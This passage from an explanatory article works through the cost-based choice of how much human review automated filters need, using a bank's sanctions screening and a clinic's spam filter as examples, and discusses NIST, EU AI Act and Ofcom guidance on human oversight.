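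| Automatic hold until a person decides | A review costs less than blocking or delivering | A delay does little harm, but a wrong decision may be permanent | Minutes to days | Reviewers can keep up with the holds | Reviewers are clearly better than the filter | Common, but reviewers have information the filter lacks |
| A person decides every block | A wrongful block or delay is far worse than a miss | Staff can deal with a miss later | Legitimate messages can't wait | Staff can read everything flagged | Too few test messages to prove the filter safe | Likely or unknown |
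| Two people decide independently | One reviewer's mistakes cost more than a second reading | A wrong decision is permanent or affects many later messages | Enough for two readings | A small number of cases | One reviewer errs too often | The two reviewers err on different messages |

One service can use several levels of oversight. After the breast cancer case, Meta improved its software's ability to recognise such posts from their text. The Oversight Board reports that over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send to human review 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically. Other nudity removals stayed automatic.

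EFF wants automation to help moderators, not replace them, for example by choosing which posts to review. Volume limits how far a large platform can follow this advice. On Twitter's 2022 traffic, reading only the 3.2 percent of tweets that the classifiers ranked highest would have taken about 3,900 reviewers a day, and about half of the hateful tweets would still have gone unread. In the EU, users of larger platforms also have a legal right to complain about a removal, so an ordinary removal can't be both automatic and final.

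### A bank that screens payments

Suppose a bank checks payments against sanctions lists. A wrongful block that nobody reverses costs 50, a payment to a sanctioned person costs 100,000, and a review costs 15, including the harm from the delay. If reviewers never err, the bank should deliver a payment without review when the chance of a true match is below 15 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00015. It should block a payment without review when that chance is above 1 − 15 ÷ 50, or 0.7, and hold payments in between for review.

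This calculation doesn't apply to true matches, because the law requires the bank to freeze the money once it knows that the recipient is on the list, however small the payment. A low score doesn't protect the bank from a fine either. OFSI fined Bank of Scotland over a customer whose name had raised no sanctions alert.

If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day and holds 1 percent of them, reviewers have 1,000 cases a day. If each case takes ten minutes, one person can decide 42 in a seven-hour day, so the bank needs 24 reviewers on duty.

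The next table multiplies and divides each price by ten, then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who wrongly blocks 5 percent of legitimate payments and releases 10 percent of true matches.

| Change | Deliver below | Block above |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.00015 | 0.70 |
| Wrongful block costs 500 | 0.00015 | 0.97 |
| Wrongful block costs 5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 (no review) |
| Miss costs 1,000,000 | 0.000015 | 0.70 |
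| Miss costs 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.70 |
| Review costs 150 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 (no review) |
| Review costs 1.5 | 0.000015 | 0.97 |
| Reviewer errs | 0.00019 | 0.0032 |

Holding payments for review still makes sense after four of the six price changes, but not when a review costs more than a wrongful block.

Allowing for reviewer mistakes changes the design more than most of the prices do. Reviewing a payment with a 1 percent chance of being a true match costs about 117, mostly because the reviewer might release a true match, while blocking it costs 49.5. If the bank took these figures literally, it would block payments that are 99 percent likely to be legitimate.

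The bank could avoid that with a better check, such as requiring two people to clear a payment independently. If their errors were independent, they would together release only 1 percent of true matches, and review would be worthwhile up to a probability of about 0.015. Alternatively, one person could ask for identity documents and compare the date of birth and passport number with the list. If this costs 30 and misses one true match in 1,000, it is worthwhile up to a probability of 0.12.

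The limit of 0.12 depends heavily on the price of a wrongful block. If that price is 500 instead of 50, the limit rises to 0.77. A bank that doesn't know which price is right should start with the higher limit, because a mistake would then lose less. For a payment with a 30 percent chance of being a true match, checking documents when the bank should have blocked loses about 27, compared with about 270 for blocking when it should have checked.

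The resulting design is:

- freeze every confirmed match,
- deliver when the probability is below 0.0002,
- hold between 0.0002 and 0.0015 until one person decides,
- hold between 0.0015 and 0.77 until someone has checked identity documents,
- block automatically above 0.77, and let the customer appeal with documents.

The bank should have two people decide independently before it exempts a customer from future matches with a list entry. A mistaken exemption would let through every later payment as well.

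### A clinic that filters spam

A clinic receives messages from patients mixed with spam. Each piece of delivered spam does 1 unit of harm, equal to the time a receptionist needs to open and delete it. A separate review uses 2 units. Wrongly blocking a message usually does little harm, but 1 in 500 wrongly blocked messages is about an emergency, and blocking it does 500,000 units of harm. The average wrongful block therefore does 1,000 units of harm.

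Blocking is therefore worthwhile only when the probability of spam is above 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.999. Review is never worthwhile, because it costs twice as much as delivering the spam. The receptionist who opens a message already decides whether it is genuine. The clinic should label suspected spam and deliver it, which means a person decides every block.

| Change | Send to review | Block above |
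|---|---:|---:|
| None | never | 0.999 |
| Wrongful block costs 10,000 | never | 0.9999 |
| Wrongful block costs 100 | never | 0.990 |
| Delivered spam costs 10 | 0.2 to 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Delivered spam costs 0.1 | never | 0.9999 |
| Review costs 20 | never | 0.999 |
| Review costs 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The clinic should still not block messages automatically under any of these changes, since the threshold for blocking never falls below 0.99. The case against human review is weaker, because review becomes worthwhile once the cost of a delivered spam message rises slightly above 2. This could happen if many advertisements delayed the reading of patients' messages. Reviewers' mistakes would reduce the range of scores worth reviewing. With the cost of delivered spam at 10 and the error rates used for the bank, the clinic should review only messages scored between 0.88 and 0.997.

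The clinic would also struggle to prove that its filter was good enough to block messages. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocks would be wrong, it would need the filter to flag about 3,000 messages without a mistake, which would take five months at 20 pieces of spam a day. Blocking would then spare the clinic at most 20 pieces of spam a day, so one missed emergency would cancel out 68 years of savings.

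Labels can also do harm if staff stop opening labelled messages. Suppose a label halves the time a receptionist spends on spam, a benefit of 0.5, but makes staff overlook 1 in 100 of the patient messages wrongly labelled as spam. Each wrong label then does an average harm of 10, so the clinic should label a message only if the probability that it is spam is above about 0.95. Labelled messages should also stay in the main inbox, because moving them to a folder that nobody opens has the same effect as blocking them. The clinic should also ask its email provider whether another filter discards messages before they arrive.

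The weight of 1 applies to advertisements, not to an attachment that could lock the clinic's records. The clinic can remove a dangerous attachment and still deliver the patient's text. The receptionist can then ask for the file again.

### Introducing the filter in stages

Both services should begin with a silent trial, in which the filter scores live messages but nobody acts on the scores. The bank keeps its existing sanctions checks running during the trial. It also tests the new filter on 299 altered versions of listed names. If the filter catches all of them, the result would support a claim that it misses no more than 1 percent of such names.

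A silent trial can't show how reviewers will behave, because they never see the filter's results. *Map*, part of the voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises evaluating oversight procedures before deploying AI in high-stakes settings. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), such tests will probably range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have an override button. The bank can plant test cases in the reviewers' queue to find out whether they use the button when they should.

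Labels come next. At the clinic, they appear beside suspected spam, and the manager compares how quickly staff open labelled and unlabelled messages from patients. At the bank, reviewers see the filter's result only after recording their own judgement, and the filter's result doesn't affect the payment. A social network can show the label to the sender instead. Meta warns people when a post they are about to publish may break its rules, so they can edit it first. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings, according to the Oversight Board.

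The bank then starts by holding a random 5 percent of the payments the filter would hold, or about 50 a day. At that volume, it can find out how long decisions take and how many customers complain before it needs all 24 reviewers. The clinic skips this stage because a held message could come from a patient who needs help now.

The bank should introduce automatic blocks last, because the evidence for them comes from held payments. While the bank holds payments scored above 0.77, people decide every one. If no more than 2 of 30 such payments are found to be legitimate, the bank can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 23 percent of automatic blocks in that range would be wrong. True matches are so rare that collecting 30 may take a long time, and until then the bank should keep holding these payments.

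### When to change the level

Before the filter goes live, when nobody is yet defending its results, an operator should choose the triggers for changing the level of oversight. NIST's *Manage* recommends setting thresholds for bypassing or switching off a system, naming the people responsible for doing so, and having a backup ready. It also recommends criteria for putting a repaired system back into use. The table gives examples for the two services.

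| Measured trigger | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's filter misses one listed name that the previous version caught | Return to the previous version | Any analyst on duty |
| Document checkers release 2 of 200 planted true matches | Require two people to clear each payment | Head of screening |
| 6 of the first 10 appeals against one rule or list entry succeed | Change its automatic blocks to holds | Any appeals reviewer |
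| A held payment has waited four hours | Call in more trained reviewers | Shift manager |
| No more than 2 of 30 held payments above 0.77 are legitimate | Begin automatic blocks above 0.77 | Risk committee |
| A receptionist finds an urgent patient message left unread because of its label | Switch off the labels | Any receptionist |
| Spam delays the opening of patient messages by more than 30 minutes | Add staff to sort suspected spam | Practice manager |

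Chance alone should rarely set off these triggers. If document checkers miss one true match in 1,000 on average, there is a less than 2 percent chance that they will release two or more of 200 planted matches. The appeals trigger is about as reliable if a quarter of appeals normally succeed.

That trigger would have caught the mistake with the Colombian police cartoon early. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98 percent of them won. At that rate, six of the first six or seven appeals would normally have succeeded. Such a high rate should have prompted a review, but Meta kept the cartoon in its bank of forbidden images until the case reached the Board.

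One person should be able to move a service to its safer setting at once, but a move that saves money should need approval from people who don't benefit from the saving. For the bank, the safer setting is to hold more payments. For the clinic, it is to deliver everything without labels, even though that uses the filter less and involves no extra checks.

Temporary changes also need an end date. If a bank lowers its thresholds on the day a government announces new sanctions, it should restore the old ones after, say, two weeks unless someone gives a written reason to extend the change.

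### What the official guidance adds

NIST advises organisations to decide how much risk they can tolerate and to give more oversight to systems where they can tolerate less. If an organisation can't work out the risks at all, it should consider not using the system. NIST also suggests considering whether a method without AI would work better. The bank could find out by testing its existing name-matching rules on the same payments. NIST describes these suggestions as voluntary rather than a checklist, and is revising the framework behind them.

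The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that human oversight of high-risk systems be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The Act doesn't extend the requirement to name matches, although a false name match can harm people in much the same way.

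Neither NIST nor the EU gives a formula for how much review is enough. The most detailed guidance for message screening comes from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) covers hash matching for sexual images shared without consent. Services should consider:

- how confident they can be in the whole system, based on documented performance,
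- how severely the image could harm the person shown or people who see it,
- what a wrong decision would do to the uploader, including lost access or income,
- how fully and quickly they could reverse it.

Ofcom expects more review when a service tunes its matching to catch as many images as possible, or uses hashes that nobody has verified. It also wants people to check samples of finished decisions and content that the system failed to detect.

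Ofcom accepts that less human review may be appropriate, even for more harmful content, if review would delay removal and the service has good reason to trust its matches. The cost formula supports this because it includes any harm done while the image stays online during review. NIST's advice doesn't necessarily conflict with Ofcom's, because oversight can also mean more audits and closer monitoring.

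The guidance is still a draft. Ofcom will finalise it when it issues the related changes to its codes. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the intimate-image measures in place. A wider set of changes went to Parliament on 16 November, according to the online safety minister, Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*. One change would keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while the service assesses it. This is a limited form of automatic hold, since the post can stay online. If neither House of Parliament objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later.

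Critics have asked whether guidance this flexible is clear enough to be law. *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) points out that Ofcom's earlier proposals for detecting fraud and other offences described how to evaluate a tool without setting concrete limits. Under human rights law, rules that restrict speech must be clear and certain. The draft guidance on human review has the same weakness, because two services could follow it and review very different shares of their matches. A single national percentage would be worse, since a service with verified hashes and one with unverified hashes need different amounts of review. Ofcom could instead require each service to publish the share it reviews and the error rates that justify it. techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that many companies' risk assessments gave Ofcom little detail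 on how they test their moderation systems.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) allows reviewers to check a sample of cases instead of every case when the work is repetitive, such as using AI to read scanned documents. It requires more detailed plans for higher-risk uses. The clinic shouldn't treat spam filtering as repetitive work, because checking a sample of blocked messages at the end of the week would be too late for a patient whose message about chest pain was blocked.

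### Prices chosen to fit a decision

A manager who has already decided what to do can choose cost estimates that justify it. If the bank's managers want to get rid of the 24 reviewers, they can lower the assumed cost of a wrongful block from 50 to 14. A review is then never worth its cost of 15, and the filter blocks every payment with a probability above 0.00014. Someone who wants the clinic to buy a blocking filter could assume that only 1 in 50,000 wrongly blocked messages describes an emergency. The average wrongful block would then cost 10 instead of 1,000, and the threshold would fall from 0.999 to 0.91. Either change would look like a minor technical detail in a long document.

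NIST's guidance offers some protection. It suggests examining possible harms with people outside the team that built the system, including those it could affect, and keeping deployment decisions independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests. The operator should also record the prices before calculating which level of oversight they support, and publish the point at which the decision would change. The prices can then be compared with what the organisation does elsewhere. For example, if the bank pays customers 50 in compensation for a late payment, a price of only 14 for refusing a payment altogether is hard to justify.

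A determined manager can get around all of this, and careful arithmetic can make a bad decision look objective. But a decision made without numbers still involves a judgement. A bank that abolishes review is treating the harm from a wrongful block as smaller than the expense of a review. If the bank writes down the figure it puts on that harm, a customer or regulator can dispute it, and the bank can check it by asking people whose payments it wrongly stopped what they lost.
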